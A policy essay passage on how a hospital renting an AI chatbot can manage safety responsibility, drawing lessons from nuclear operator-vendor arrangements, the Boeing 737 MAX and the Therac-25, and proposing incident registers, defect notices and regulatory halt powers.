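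Article 25 exists largely to close this gap. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) points out that real supply chains are often more complex and changeable than the fixed roles in the Act. The credit tool might use a model from one company, a filter from another and a search service from a third, and the bank would need an agreement with each. If any one of them didn't cooperate, the bank could be unable to comply.

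The AI Office may publish voluntary model contract terms for these agreements. They would help a bank much more if it does not know what to ask for than if its supplier refuses to negotiate. Removing the bank's duties would not solve the problem either, because the bank chooses to use the tool on its applicants and would have less reason to test it without those duties. It would make more sense to give every client the documentation and notice of changes automatically, and leave only unusual requests to negotiation. Article 53 comes close to this, but it does not include test results or a duty to warn clients.

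### Whether the rules favour large suppliers

Much of the cost of compliance is fixed. If lawyers, questionnaires and audits cost a supplier €3 million a year, that is 0.01 per cent of revenue for a supplier with €30 billion and 10 per cent for one with €30 million. A large cloud company can also write one set of DORA terms and reuse it for every bank. A bank in a hurry will probably choose the supplier whose paperwork is ready, even if a smaller one has a safer model.

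Earlier European regulation increased concentration among suppliers, at least for a time. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg studied more than 27,000 websites for *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023). In the week after the EU's data-protection law took effect in 2018, the sites cut their use of outside technology suppliers by 15 per cent. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, and concentration rose by 17 per cent. Both changes had faded overall by the end of the year but persisted in advertising, which regulators watched most closely. The effect may be different for model providers, because a bank cannot drop its only model as easily as a website can drop an advertising tool.

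EU legislators have tried to limit the burden these laws place on suppliers. Smaller companies that build high-risk systems can use simplified documentation, and the heaviest model duties apply only to models with systemic risk. DORA's direct supervision applies to suppliers that are already critical. The Data Act should help small suppliers win clients from large ones, because it makes switching suppliers cheaper.

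Shared audits could reduce the cost further. If 200 banks each spend two days a year auditing the same small provider, it hosts auditors for 400 days. If the banks jointly hire one team for 20 days, the provider spends 95 per cent less time hosting auditors, and the team can look more closely than each bank could in two days. But all 200 banks would share that team's blind spots, so they should probably change auditors every few years.

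## Nuclear operators and reactor vendors

A power company that runs a reactor is in much the same position as a bank that must answer for a credit tool it cannot fully inspect. Power companies usually buy their reactors from a vendor such as Westinghouse, General Electric or Russia's Rosatom, whose engineers know far more about the design than the buyer's do. Article 9 of the *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994), which almost every country with nuclear power has joined, still gives "prime responsibility" for a plant's safety to the holder of its licence, normally the operator. Under the Convention, a licence can cover siting, design and construction as well as operation, so an operator cannot excuse a design fault by blaming the vendor.

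This rule alone would leave the operator as exposed as the hospital with its chatbot. Regulators and the industry have therefore spent decades making sure operators know enough, and get enough information from their suppliers, to meet this responsibility.

### The intelligent customer

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects every operator to be an "intelligent customer", able to recognise when it needs outside work, specify and supervise that work, and judge the result. ONR's *Licensee Core Safety and Intelligent Customer Capabilities* (2024) tells inspectors how to check this. If a contractor writes a plant's safety case, the documented argument that the plant is safe, the operator must know enough to confirm that the contractor used the right data and a suitable method, to challenge the conclusions, and to lead the presentation to the regulator. It need not be able to repeat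 the detailed analysis.

The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) regards the vendor as "a key external resource", not as part of the operator's own safety capability, even early in a project, when the vendor may hold most of the knowledge. A new operator must plan how it will take over that knowledge before the plant starts. If it relies on a single specialist firm for essential work, it must also plan for the end of that contract. According to ONR, decisions about contractors contributed directly to events during the construction of reactors at Flamanville in France and Olkiluoto in Finland, and to the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil-rig explosion.

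Under the guidance, operators can apply less scrutiny to work that matters less for safety. They can also count some long-term contractors as part of their own capability if they train and manage them like employees. Counting contractors this way helps operators that struggle to recruit, but an operator that relied heavily on them could be left with few people if the contracts ended.

A hospital could copy much of this for its recovery chatbot without a nuclear operator's budget. It would need a clinician and a technical specialist who can specify what the chatbot must do, choose the test questions, understand a supplier's test report and recommend against an update. An engineer on loan from the model provider would not count as the specialist. A chatbot that only gives visiting hours would need far less of this expertise.

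ONR has leverage because it can withhold a site licence until it is satisfied that the applicant has adequate management, safety arrangements and resources. But a hospital generally needs no such licence to put a chatbot on its website, so its lack of intelligent customer capability may go unnoticed until something goes wrong.

### The design authority

A reactor may run for 40 years or more, longer than the careers of the people who designed it. *Maintaining the Design Integrity of Nuclear Installations Throughout Their Operating Life* (INSAG-19, 2003), published by the International Atomic Energy Agency, addresses the resulting loss of knowledge. When a plant enters service, the design firms hand over safety analyses and manuals but keep much of the specialised knowledge. Over several decades, some of these firms may be taken over or disappear. Westinghouse filed for bankruptcy protection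 in 2017, though it survived.

The IAEA report recommends that each operator set up a design authority, an internal group that preserves the knowledge behind the plant's design and whose approval is required for every change to it. The operator can assign parts of the plant, such as the reactor system, to "responsible designers", which are often the original suppliers. These designers then have a formal duty to maintain their expertise, but the operator keeps overall responsibility.

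Suppose an operator wants to replace an old cooling pump with an otherwise better model that draws more current when it starts. The design authority would check whether the emergency generators could still start it along with everything else they have to power. Someone who knew only about pumps could miss this, which is why the World Nuclear Association's *Implementation of the Design Authority Within a Nuclear Operating Organization* (2017) calls for the design authority to include electrical, mechanical and civil engineers, safety specialists and people who run the plant.

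Under ONR's *Design Authority Capability* (2025), the design authority group should be independent of the managers who run the plant, report to the board, and be able to reject a design change or recommend that the plant stop operating. It must understand the reasons for the design and the designers' assumptions, and be able to reproduce their calculations if necessary, usually with their help. Contracts with responsible designers should let the operator inspect their competence, and the operator should plan for a designer's insolvency or takeover.

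Operators often find it difficult to acquire and keep design knowledge about their plants. The World Nuclear Association's *Design Knowledge and Design Change Management in the Operation of Nuclear Fleets* points out that some operators are new or small, and that a turnkey purchase, in which the vendor delivers a finished plant, can make this knowledge harder to acquire. The IAEA's *Design Basis Reconstitution for Long Term Operation of Nuclear Power Plants* (2023) describes problems since the 1980s with lost or unclear design information, sometimes because relations with a vendor had broken off. Operators often discovered the gap only when they planned a major change, such as raising a plant's power. Some abandoned efforts to rebuild the missing knowledge because they had tried to recover too much at once.

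The hospital could have its own small design authority. It could record the model version, instructions, leaflets and filter settings, with the reason for each choice, and require one named person's approval for any change. If the software company proposed deleting a line about kidney disease from the instructions to save money, the record would show that clinicians had added it after the chatbot recommended ibuprofen to a patient with failing kidneys.

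This covers the application but not the model. The hospital cannot reject an update to a hosted model, although it can sometimes stay on a fixed version until the provider retires it. A better contract also would not get it the kind of explanation that a reactor designer can give, because the model provider does not have one. A designer can produce the calculation that determined the thickness of a pipe, but nobody at a model provider can point to a comparable calculation for why the model warned one patient about ibuprofen and not another.

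### Reporting defects

In the United States, suppliers of safety-related nuclear parts, and of related services such as design and testing, must by law report serious defects, whatever their contracts say. The requirement is in Part 21 of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's regulations, *Reporting of Defects and Noncompliance* (eCFR, 1977, with amendments up to 2026).

Suppose a company that makes valves for reactors discovers that one batch contains the wrong steel. The rule sets the following deadlines:

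1. The company has 60 days from the date it documents the problem to evaluate whether it could create a substantial safety hazard. If it needs longer, it must send the commission an interim report within the same 60 days.
2. If it finds such a hazard, it must tell a director or senior officer within five working days.
3. That person must notify the commission within two days, and in writing within 30 days. The written report must include what the company knows about where the faulty valves are and what it is doing about them.

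If the company cannot judge the danger because it does not know how the plants use its valves, it must tell the buyers within five working days of realising this, so that they can evaluate it. It must keep a list of its buyers for ten years after delivery. A director who knowingly fails to report faces a civil penalty, and wilful violations can be crimes.

The rule requires action as soon as practicable, but its outer limits are not especially strict. A company could take about 69 days to give its first notice of a confirmed defect, so OpenAI's 30-day delay in reporting the Medicare breach would have been within the limits. The rule's main advantage is that it applies to every supplier of these parts and makes a named person answerable. The hospital's software company buys on standard terms and cannot negotiate such a duty. The model provider may also be unable to warn the hospital directly,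 because it does not always know which organisations the software company serves.

Makers of ordinary commercial parts are exempt from Part 21, because they sell to everyone and may not know that a part will end up in a reactor. Before such a part can serve a safety function, an organisation must identify the characteristics that matter for safety and verify them through tests, inspections or analysis, a process the regulation calls dedication. That organisation then takes on the duty to report defects.

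A general-purpose AI model resembles a commercial part, and the hospital's software company resembles the organisation that dedicates it. The company could list the essential characteristics (the chatbot warns patients on blood thinners about ibuprofen, and sends anyone with heavy bleeding to the emergency line) and test each one. But for nuclear power plants, a part qualifies as commercial-grade only if the buyer can verify all of its essential characteristics. To verify a very low rate of dangerous answers, the company would need the 30,000 clean trials calculated earlier, and would have to repeat them after each update. If the same rule applied here, the model would not qualify, and its maker would have the full duties of a nuclear supplier. The maker could reasonably object that it did not design the model for surgical patients, and it might then ban medical uses instead of accepting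 those duties.

### Owners' groups and WANO

A supplier may learn about a fault at one plant and not warn the others. On 24 September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor supplied by Babcock & Wilcox. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water, but the reactor was at low power and suffered no serious damage. Early in 1978, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox urged the company to send its customers clearer instructions. It had not done so by 28 March 1979, when a similar valve stuck open in another of its reactors, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators there made much the same mistake, and part of the core melted.

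Operators responded by sharing more information with one another, so that they no longer depended on a vendor to pass it on. American operators founded an institute to inspect one another's plants and circulate lessons. Owners' groups, whose members run reactors of the same type, pool fault reports and share the cost of engineering studies. In 1989, after the Chernobyl accident of 1986, operators from around the world founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which sends teams of experts from other companies to review each plant. WANO keeps its reviews confidential, which probably makes operators more candid but prevents the public from checking whether a plant acted on the advice.

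The World Nuclear Association, which represents the industry, argues that operators with similar reactors should coordinate their design changes to learn from one another and adopt the same solutions. Hospitals that use the same chatbot could benefit in the same way. If an update causes a dangerous error in one answer in 5,000, and each hospital checks 300 answers a month, a single hospital has about a 6 per cent chance of seeing the error in the first month. Among 40 hospitals that pool their results, the chance that at least one sees it is about 91 per cent. The group could also employ a specialist that no member can afford alone, and ask the supplier for advance notice of updates on their behalf.

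Such a group would work only if its members ran the same version with similar instructions, had contracts that let them share results, and were willing to admit mistakes. Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), the operator of Fukushima Daiichi, belonged to WANO, so membership does not guarantee that an operator will deal with a hazard it knows about.

### Fukushima Daiichi Unit 1

GE supplied Unit 1 of Fukushima Daiichi under a turnkey contract, and the unit entered commercial service in March 1971. On 11 March 2011, an earthquake cut off the plant's outside power. The backup generators started, but about 50 minutes after the earthquake a tsunami about 14 metres high reached the buildings, which stood 10 metres above sea level. Unit 1 lost its generators, electrical panels and batteries. Its core probably began to melt that evening, and the cores of Units 2 and 3 melted over the following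 days.

Reliance on the vendor contributed to the accident in at least one way. Unit 1's generators stood in the basement of the turbine building, where they were sheltered from tornadoes but exposed to flooding, and its main panels were little higher. Several engineers have since said that the layout followed American practice, which was meant to protect against tornadoes more than tsunamis, and that TEPCO had too little experience at the time to question it.

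Loss of design knowledge may also have played a part. Unit 1 had an isolation condenser, a device that cools the reactor without pumps by passing steam through a tank of water. It started automatically after the earthquake, but the operators stopped it because the reactor was cooling too fast. They then turned part of it on and off by hand, and last shut it off minutes before the tsunami cut the power. Losing control power also triggered a signal to close more valves, because the designers had wanted the system to isolate itself if its controls failed. For hours, managers believed the condenser was cooling the reactor. A government investigation found that none of the operators on duty had used the condenser before that day. The vendor's design made the condenser's state harder to judge, but TEPCO had had 40 years to train its staff.

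TEPCO's own decisions mattered more. It had cut the site down from a cliff about 35 metres high, partly to reach firmer ground and make it easier to pump seawater. The original design assumed a tsunami of about 3 metres. TEPCO raised its estimate to 5.7 metres in 2002, and in 2008 its staff calculated that a wave could exceed 15 metres. The World Nuclear Association says a design authority should review a plant's assumptions in light of such findings. TEPCO's managers asked for further study and did not build new defences in the meantime. Japanese courts have since disagreed about whether the managers should have acted on the calculation.

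TEPCO did change other parts of the design, adding generators at several units in the 1990s. Two of them, serving Units 2 and 4, survived the tsunami, but the panels meant to distribute their power were in basements and flooded. A review of the whole plant might have caught this weakness.

Japan's regulator also failed. Article 8 of the *Convention on nuclear safety* requires effective separation between a country's regulator and any body that promotes nuclear energy. Japan's regulator was part of the economy ministry, which promoted it. Under official guidelines, designers did not need to consider a long loss of power, because workers were expected to restore it soon. In 2012, a commission set up by Japan's parliament called the accident man-made and concluded that the regulator and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cause a complete loss of power.

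Two comparisons suggest that the turnkey contract was not the main cause. Unit 3 also melted down, although the Japanese company Toshiba had built it. The Onagawa plant was closer to the earthquake and had reactors of the same general family, but it shut down safely after a wave of about 13 metres. Its operator, Tohoku Electric, had chosen a site nearly 15 metres above the sea.

Under Japanese law, TEPCO alone was liable to the victims, without limit, and GE was exempt. Many countries have similar laws. These laws help victims, who do not have to prove which company caused their losses, but they give vendors less financial reason to look for faults in plants they have delivered.

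A client that rents an AI model can inherit its supplier's assumptions, as TEPCO did. For example, an American model's answers may refer to acetaminophen, a painkiller sold in Britain as paracetamol. A patient in Leeds who does not know that these are the same drug might take a full dose of both. The model could pass every test at an American hospital, so a British hospital has to check for such differences itself.

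After the accident, Japan set up an independent regulator and made every reactor meet new safety rules before restarting. In November 2024 the regulator refused a restart for the first time, at Unit 2 of the Tsuruga plant, because it could not rule out an active fault beneath the reactor. European law also lets regulators stop a plant. The 2008 proposal for the EU's nuclear safety directive, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2008)790* (2008), includes the power to suspend operation. A client whose chatbot seems unsafe usually has to decide for itself whether to switch it off, even if doing so would be expensive or embarrassing.

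### Replacing Russian fuel

Soviet-designed reactors use hexagonal bundles of fuel rods, whereas most Western reactors use square ones. For decades, most operators of Soviet-designed reactors could buy fuel only from Russia. Ukraine began to qualify fuel from Westinghouse long before the full-scale Russian invasion of 2022.

| Year | Step in Ukraine |
|---|---|
| 2000 | Ukraine and the United States start a project to qualify Westinghouse fuel |
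| 2005 | Unit 3 of the South Ukraine plant takes six test assemblies |
| 2010 | The unit takes its first full batch, 42 assemblies |
| 2012 | Operators find damaged Westinghouse assemblies during refuelling, and further loading stops |
| 2015 | The unit takes assemblies with a stronger design |
| 2018 | The unit runs entirely on Westinghouse fuel |
| 2023 | Westinghouse fuel enters a smaller type of Soviet-designed reactor, at the Rivne plant |

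The first reactor took 18 years to change supplier completely. Its core holds 163 assemblies, and the operator replaces only about a quarter at each refuelling, so old and new fuel must share the core for years. Engineers had to show that water would flow properly through both, that the assemblies would not damage one another, and that the control rods would still drop into place. The regulator had to approve each stage. The damage in 2012 appeared only after two years with larger numbers of the new assemblies, which suggests the cautious pace was sensible. When Russia invaded, Ukraine already had a tested alternative for its larger reactors, and in June 2022 it signed a deal for Westinghouse to supply all its plants.

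Later operators moved much faster because they could build on Ukraine's experience. Bulgaria's Kozloduy plant signed with Westinghouse in December 2022 and loaded the first assemblies into Unit 5 in 2024. The plant still needed approval from Bulgaria's regulator and chose to replace the Russian fuel in stages.

A second supplier can also be worse at first. The Czech plant at Temelín started with Westinghouse fuel in 2000, but some assemblies bent and twisted, and the plant switched to Russian fuel in 2010. In 2022 its owner signed new contracts with Westinghouse and the French company Framatome. Finland's Loviisa plant used some Western fuel in the 2000s, then returned to Russian fuel alone. The Western supplier stopped making that type and had to restart development before it could deliver again in 2024. An operator that wants a second supplier may therefore have to keep buying from it,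 even when the first is cheaper.

Replacing an AI model takes weeks or months rather than years, but some of the same practices make sense. A hospital could send a few per cent of patients' questions to a second model, which is like loading six test assemblies. Hospitals that published their test results for a backup model could save other hospitals much of the work, as Ukraine did for Bulgaria. But fuel is easier to stockpile. An operator can keep a spare batch in storage, and a loaded reactor can typically run for a year or more without a delivery. A client can store an AI model only if its weights are open.

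### Frequent updates and remote control

The nuclear arrangements depend on the operator controlling the plant. GE could not change Unit 1 from California, and Westinghouse cannot remove fuel from a running reactor. Anthropic, however, can replace a filter, retire a model or suspend a hospital's account remotely. ONR requires the operator to be the "controlling mind" for any work that affects safety. A hospital cannot fill that role for a component that its supplier can alter overnight, and it would be unfair to hold it as responsible for the results as a nuclear operator.

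Legislators could deal with this by making the provider responsible for harm caused by changes it imposes, or by requiring it to let clients keep an approved version for a minimum period, such as a year. The second option would cost the provider more, because it would have to run and protect several versions at once, and attackers could target the oldest. Remote control also has safety advantages. A provider can block a new jailbreak for all its clients within weeks or even hours, while nuclear operators may have to wait for a planned shutdown to replace a faulty part.

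The pace of change differs just as much. Anthropic released three versions of Fable between June and November 2026. If the hospital needed eight weeks to test and approve each one, as in the earlier example, it would spend 24 weeks on the three, or about the whole period. A nuclear design authority can examine every change because a reactor's basic design lasts for decades. The hospital would have to sort changes by risk, giving minor updates a quick check and new models a full review, and it can do this only if the provider describes what has changed.

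Finally, AI has far more users than nuclear power has operators. In its ninth national report under the convention, the UK government listed two companies with licences for the country's 15 power reactors that still held fuel and one plant under construction. ONR can know both companies well. Britain has hundreds of hospitals and many thousands of other organisations that rent AI models, and no regulator could examine each of them so closely. A regulator could instead examine a few model providers, and require a licence only for uses where a wrong answer could kill somebody.

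## Airlines, hospitals and equipment manufacturers

Nuclear regulators oversee few enough operators to know each one well, but aviation regulators deal with hundreds of airlines. Many of these airlines fly the same aircraft with the same software, so their position is closer to that of organisations that rent an AI model. No airline could redesign a Boeing 737, and few could check its flight software, so the law divides responsibility for safety between the manufacturer, the airlines and the regulators.

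### How an aircraft stays airworthy

Before airlines can fly a new aircraft model, the manufacturer's home regulator must approve its design by issuing a type certificate. For Boeing, that regulator is the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The duties that follow, called continuing airworthiness, last as long as the aircraft fly.

| Party | Duty | Nearest equivalent for a hospital's chatbot |
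|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Keep the approved design, report dangerous defects, issue maintenance instructions | The model provider maintains the model but has no general duty to tell clients about defects |
| Airline | Maintain its aircraft, train pilots, report failures | The hospital and software company test and keep logs, but have nowhere shared to report |
| Home regulator | Order changes or ground the fleet | None for most chatbots |
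| Other countries' regulators | Accept the home regulator's decisions or set stricter rules | None for most chatbots |

Regulators order changes through legally binding airworthiness directives, which state the unsafe condition, which aircraft have it, what airlines must do and by when. US rules give a manufacturer 24 hours to report certain failures, while a nuclear supplier can take roughly 69 days. But the 24 hours begin only when the manufacturer determines that such a failure has occurred, so a defect it considers harmless may go unreported.

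### What Boeing told airlines and pilots

The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. Its engines are larger than those of earlier 737s and mounted in a different position, which made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). If a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, a small wing at the tail. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS relied on only one.

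Pilots did not know that MCAS existed. In March 2016, Boeing managers approved a more powerful version of MCAS, and hours later Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. The officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. The committee's staff could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the two steps.

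Boeing had a financial reason to play down the system. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for pilots who already flew the previous 737. Southwest had ordered 200 aircraft, with options on 191 more, so the requirement could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million. In 2017, some foreign airlines asked about simulator training, and Boeing's chief technical pilot talked one of them out of it. That airline had tried to act as an intelligent customer, but Boeing held the information that would have justified the training.

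Boeing also delivered aircraft with a warning that did not work. The AOA Disagree alert appears when the two angle-of-attack sensors give different readings, which suggests that one is faulty. It was supposed to be standard, but a software error meant it worked only on aircraft with an optional display, which more than 80 per cent of the fleet lacked. Boeing found the error in August 2017 but did not plan to correct it until 2020. It drafted a notice to airlines but never sent it. A year later, it gave the Indonesian airline Lion Air a manual that described the alert as if it worked.

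The FAA did not consider the alert necessary for safety, but its acting head told the committee that once the alert was part of the approved design, every aircraft had to have a working one. Suppose a model provider states in its documentation that a filter checks every answer about drugs, but a software error turns the filter off for clients that haven't bought an optional dashboard. A hospital without the dashboard might have a claim for breach of contract, but no regulator has approved a design that includes the filter.

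### The two crashes

On 28 October 2018, a mechanic fitted a Lion Air 737 MAX with a second-hand sensor that a repair company had miscalibrated. On the next flight, MCAS pushed the nose down. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew to cut electrical power to the stabiliser, and they landed safely in Jakarta. The captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log but left out the most useful information, that the crew had cut the power. The next day's crew, flying the same aircraft for the same airline, did not know this. They counteracted MCAS more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

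In early November, Boeing and the FAA told pilots how to respond to unexpected stabiliser movements, but neither mentioned MCAS. The FAA had deleted a reference to MCAS from its draft. Boeing explained the system to airlines on 10 November, after they had asked about it. In December, the FAA estimated in a risk assessment that without a software fix, the fleet could have 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, killing more than 2,900 people. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix.

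On 10 March 2019, a sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX began giving false readings soon after take-off from Addis Ababa. MCAS activated four times, and the aircraft crashed about six minutes into the flight, killing all 157 people on board. This crash and the earlier one killed 346 people in total. China, the European Union and Canada grounded the 737 MAX before the FAA did. The FAA grounded it on 13 March, after flight data and wreckage suggested a link between the crashes.

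The airlines may have contributed too. Euronews (2019) reports that Indonesian investigators blamed the Lion Air crash on design flaws, inadequate training and maintenance problems. But both captains had more than 5,000 hours' experience on 737s, and better maintenance would not have changed a design in which one bad sensor could repeatedly force the nose down.

### Delegated certification

The FAA had left much of the checking to Boeing. Under a programme called Organization Designation Authorization, selected Boeing employees examined parts of the design on the FAA's behalf. Most aviation regulators delegate because manufacturers have expertise that regulators lack. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, accepts that even extensive delegation can be safe if the regulator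 supervises it properly. But the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's work independently, perhaps partly because it was short of experienced engineers.

Boeing's employees had information that could have alerted the FAA. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and described the result as "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. At least four of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about the test, but the House committee found no evidence that any of them had told the agency, and the rules did not require them to. In a 2016 Boeing survey of employees who acted for the FAA, 39 per cent of respondents said they felt undue pressure.

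Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the aircraft had complied with the rules, which the committee's staff took as proof that the system was fundamentally flawed. The chairman of the Joint Authorities Technical Review credited the same certification process with helping to achieve a worldwide average of one fatal airliner crash per 2.5 to 3 million flights, but warned that a complex aircraft can meet every rule and still be unsafe. Delegation probably works best for familiar equipment and worst for a new system that changes late in the project, as MCAS did.

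AI developers have more freedom than Boeing had, because they mostly choose their own tests and decide whether the results are good enough. It makes sense for their staff to do much of the testing, since they know the model best. But an outside evaluator would need enough expertise to choose the tests itself, and staff would need a safe way to report a bad result to somebody outside the company.

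### Repair and reform

The 737 MAX stayed grounded in the United States for 20 months. The FAA (2020) spent more than 60,000 staff hours on its review. Boeing changed MCAS so that it uses both sensors, activates only once each time the nose rises too far, and leaves pilots enough control to counter it. Boeing also made the disagreement alert work on every aircraft. Airlines had to test the sensors on each aircraft before flying it again, and pilots needed extra training. EASA, the European regulator, did its own extended design review rather than simply accept the FAA's decision. Its *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021) summarises that review and sets the conditions for flying in the EU.

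In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The law requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of systems like MCAS. It also gives the FAA more control over which company employees act on the agency's behalf and penalises managers who interfere with those employees' work.

The FAA acted faster in January 2024, when a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight. It grounded 171 aircraft the next day, and airlines that inspected theirs found loose bolts on some of them. But Boeing had delivered the damaged aircraft without the four bolts meant to hold the panel in place, so the reforms had not fixed the problems in its factory.

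### The Therac-25

In the 1980s, hospitals similarly depended on the maker of a radiotherapy machine, but regulators protected them much less. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25, made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), gave six patients massive overdoses, killing at least three. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) called these the most serious computer-related accidents then known outside the military.

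The Therac-25 could treat patients with a weak electron beam, or fire a beam about a hundred times stronger at a metal target to make X-rays. The strong beam must never reach a patient without the target in place. AECL's previous model had separate hardware to prevent this, but the Therac-25 relied on software.

| Date | Hospital | AECL's response |
|---|---|---|
| June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | Told the hospital's physicist that the suspected fault was impossible |
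| July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | Suspected a faulty switch, but could not reproduce the problem |
| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | Denied that the machine could have caused the injury, and wrote that there had apparently been no similar cases |
| March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | Reportedly said that it knew of no other overdoses |
| April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | Confirmed a software fault after the hospital had reproduced it |
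| January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | Found a second software fault |

The Tyler hospital was the first to have two accidents, which happened three weeks apart and produced the same error message. Its physicist and the machine's operator retyped the treatment instructions until they could make the message reappear. They found that if an operator chose X-rays by mistake and corrected the entry within about eight seconds, the software could miss part of the correction and fire the strong beam without the target. AECL's engineers had failed to reproduce the fault, apparently because they typed more slowly.

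Users then began to organise. At a conference of medical physicists in August 1986, they compared safety devices they had added to their own machines and complained to AECL's representative about how little the company told them. In the group's newsletter, the physicist from Marietta listed other faults and asked whether the machine relied too much on software for safety. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had already declared the machine defective in May. It also objected to AECL's first warning, which told hospitals to disable a keyboard key without explaining what could happen if they used it.

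The users could put pressure on AECL but could not repair the software themselves. After the second Yakima accident, American and Canadian regulators pressed for hospitals to stop routine treatment with the machine. AECL's final repair plan, in the summer of 1987, included hardware that could shut off the beam independently of the software. Canada's regulator had asked for extra hardware protection in November 1985, before four of the six accidents.

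According to Leveson and Turner, wrong or incomplete requirements cause more accidents than programming mistakes like these. MCAS is more typical, because the software did what Boeing had designed it to do. Similarly, if the instructions for the hospital's chatbot leave out kidney disease, testing whether the model follows them will not reveal the omission.

Hardware backups can have the same weakness. In *The Therac-25*, a retrospective on the case, Leveson warns that software often controls the backups still in use. The hospital should therefore make sure the switch that sends patients to a nurse still works when the chatbot's software fails.

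### Why one client rarely sees the pattern

In both cases, each client saw few failures, while the manufacturer had the design and could combine reports from every client. A hospital with a single injured patient could easily suspect an electric shock or an unusual reaction to treatment. A similar second injury would make coincidence much less likely, but most hospitals never had a second injury.

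Suppose a fault in a chatbot seriously misleads six patients a year, spread at random over 40 hospitals. Each hospital can expect 0.15 cases a year. Under the Poisson distribution, which describes rare, independent events, the chance that a given hospital has at least two is 1 − *e*^(−0.15) × (1 + 0.15), or about 1 per cent. Somebody who received reports of every case from all 40 hospitals would have a 98 per cent chance of seeing at least two. If hospitals noticed and reported only a third of the cases, that chance would fall to 59 per cent.

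But the company that receives the reports may have reasons to reassure its clients. AECL had heard about the injuries at Marietta and Hamilton before it told Yakima that there had apparently been no similar cases, though it may have sincerely believed that those injuries had other causes. A hospital should ask its supplier in writing about similar cases, including suspected ones.

A model provider could see even more than Boeing or AECL, because it also runs the product. If it stores the conversations, it can search for every patient who asked about ibuprofen and a blood thinner. But it cannot see which of those patients later started bleeding. Only the hospital might learn that, so neither can measure the harm without the other's information.

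### Shared incident records

Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential system through which American pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics can report safety problems. Because the reports go to NASA, manufacturers cannot withhold them. NASA removes names before sharing reports, and the FAA generally waives penalties for people who report an unintentional violation within ten days, so people can admit mistakes at little risk to themselves.

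Crashes also receive a formal investigation, usually led by the country where they happen. Indonesia led the investigation of the Lion Air crash, and Australian specialists helped recover data from the flight recorders, according to the ATSB's *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain involving Boeing 737* (2019). Leveson points out in *Medical Devices* that the Therac-25 accidents never had an official investigation, so information about how AECL developed and checked the software is incomplete.

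Medicine was slower to share reports. When the Therac-25 accidents happened, American hospitals had no legal duty to tell the FDA about injuries from medical devices. A 1990 law required them to report deaths to the FDA and serious injuries to the manufacturer. The FDA publishes many device reports in a searchable database. Since 2014, two American professional societies have sponsored a confidential system where radiotherapy clinics can report errors and near misses.

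Hospitals could set up a similar register for chatbots. Each report would need the question, the answer, the model version, the filters, the application's instructions and what happened to the patient. It should also include how staff stopped the problem, which was missing from the Lion Air log. Removing a patient's name might not protect her privacy if her messages describe a rare illness. Many incidents would go unreported, so the register would be better at revealing new kinds of failure than at measuring how common they are.

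### Defect notices and the power to stop use

The duty to report defects would be one of the easiest aviation rules to apply to AI. EU law already requires providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators, but not to clients. A broader rule could require providers to warn both regulators and clients within days of first suspecting a serious fault. It should cover safeguards that do not work, even if the provider considers them optional, because clients may rely on them. Too many notices would also cause problems, so providers would need to separate urgent warnings from routine corrections.

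Giving a regulator the power to stop the use of a product is harder but could help clients. An airline that grounds its own aircraft loses money while its competitors keep flying, and a hospital that switches off its chatbot has to pay nurses to answer the questions the chatbot handled. If a regulator orders everyone to stop, no client is at a disadvantage for being careful.

The American order that took Fable 5 offline in June 2026 showed that a government can stop a model, but airworthiness directives are a better example to follow. They are public and specific, and usually specify what operators must do to resume operation. A health regulator could order hospitals to stop using one version of a model for questions about drugs, while allowing them to keep using it for questions about visiting hours.

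The regulator would still have to decide how much evidence it needs. After the first 737 MAX crash, the FAA defended its decision not to ground the aircraft by saying it lacked the data, although it had predicted more crashes in its own risk assessment. A mistaken halt can also hurt patients if nobody else is available to answer them. A regulator could reduce the pressure on itself by deciding in advance what level of estimated harm would justify a halt.

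### Where AI differs from aircraft

Much of the aviation system depends on an approved design. The missing AOA Disagree alert was clearly a defect because the type certificate covered it. No comparable document specifies how a model should answer a question about ibuprofen. A chatbot can also answer one patient well and the next badly without any part having broken.

Aircraft designs also change slowly enough for a long review. The FAA took 20 months to approve the repaired 737 MAX. At the pace of Anthropic's Fable releases, most clients would have stopped using a model before a review that long ended.

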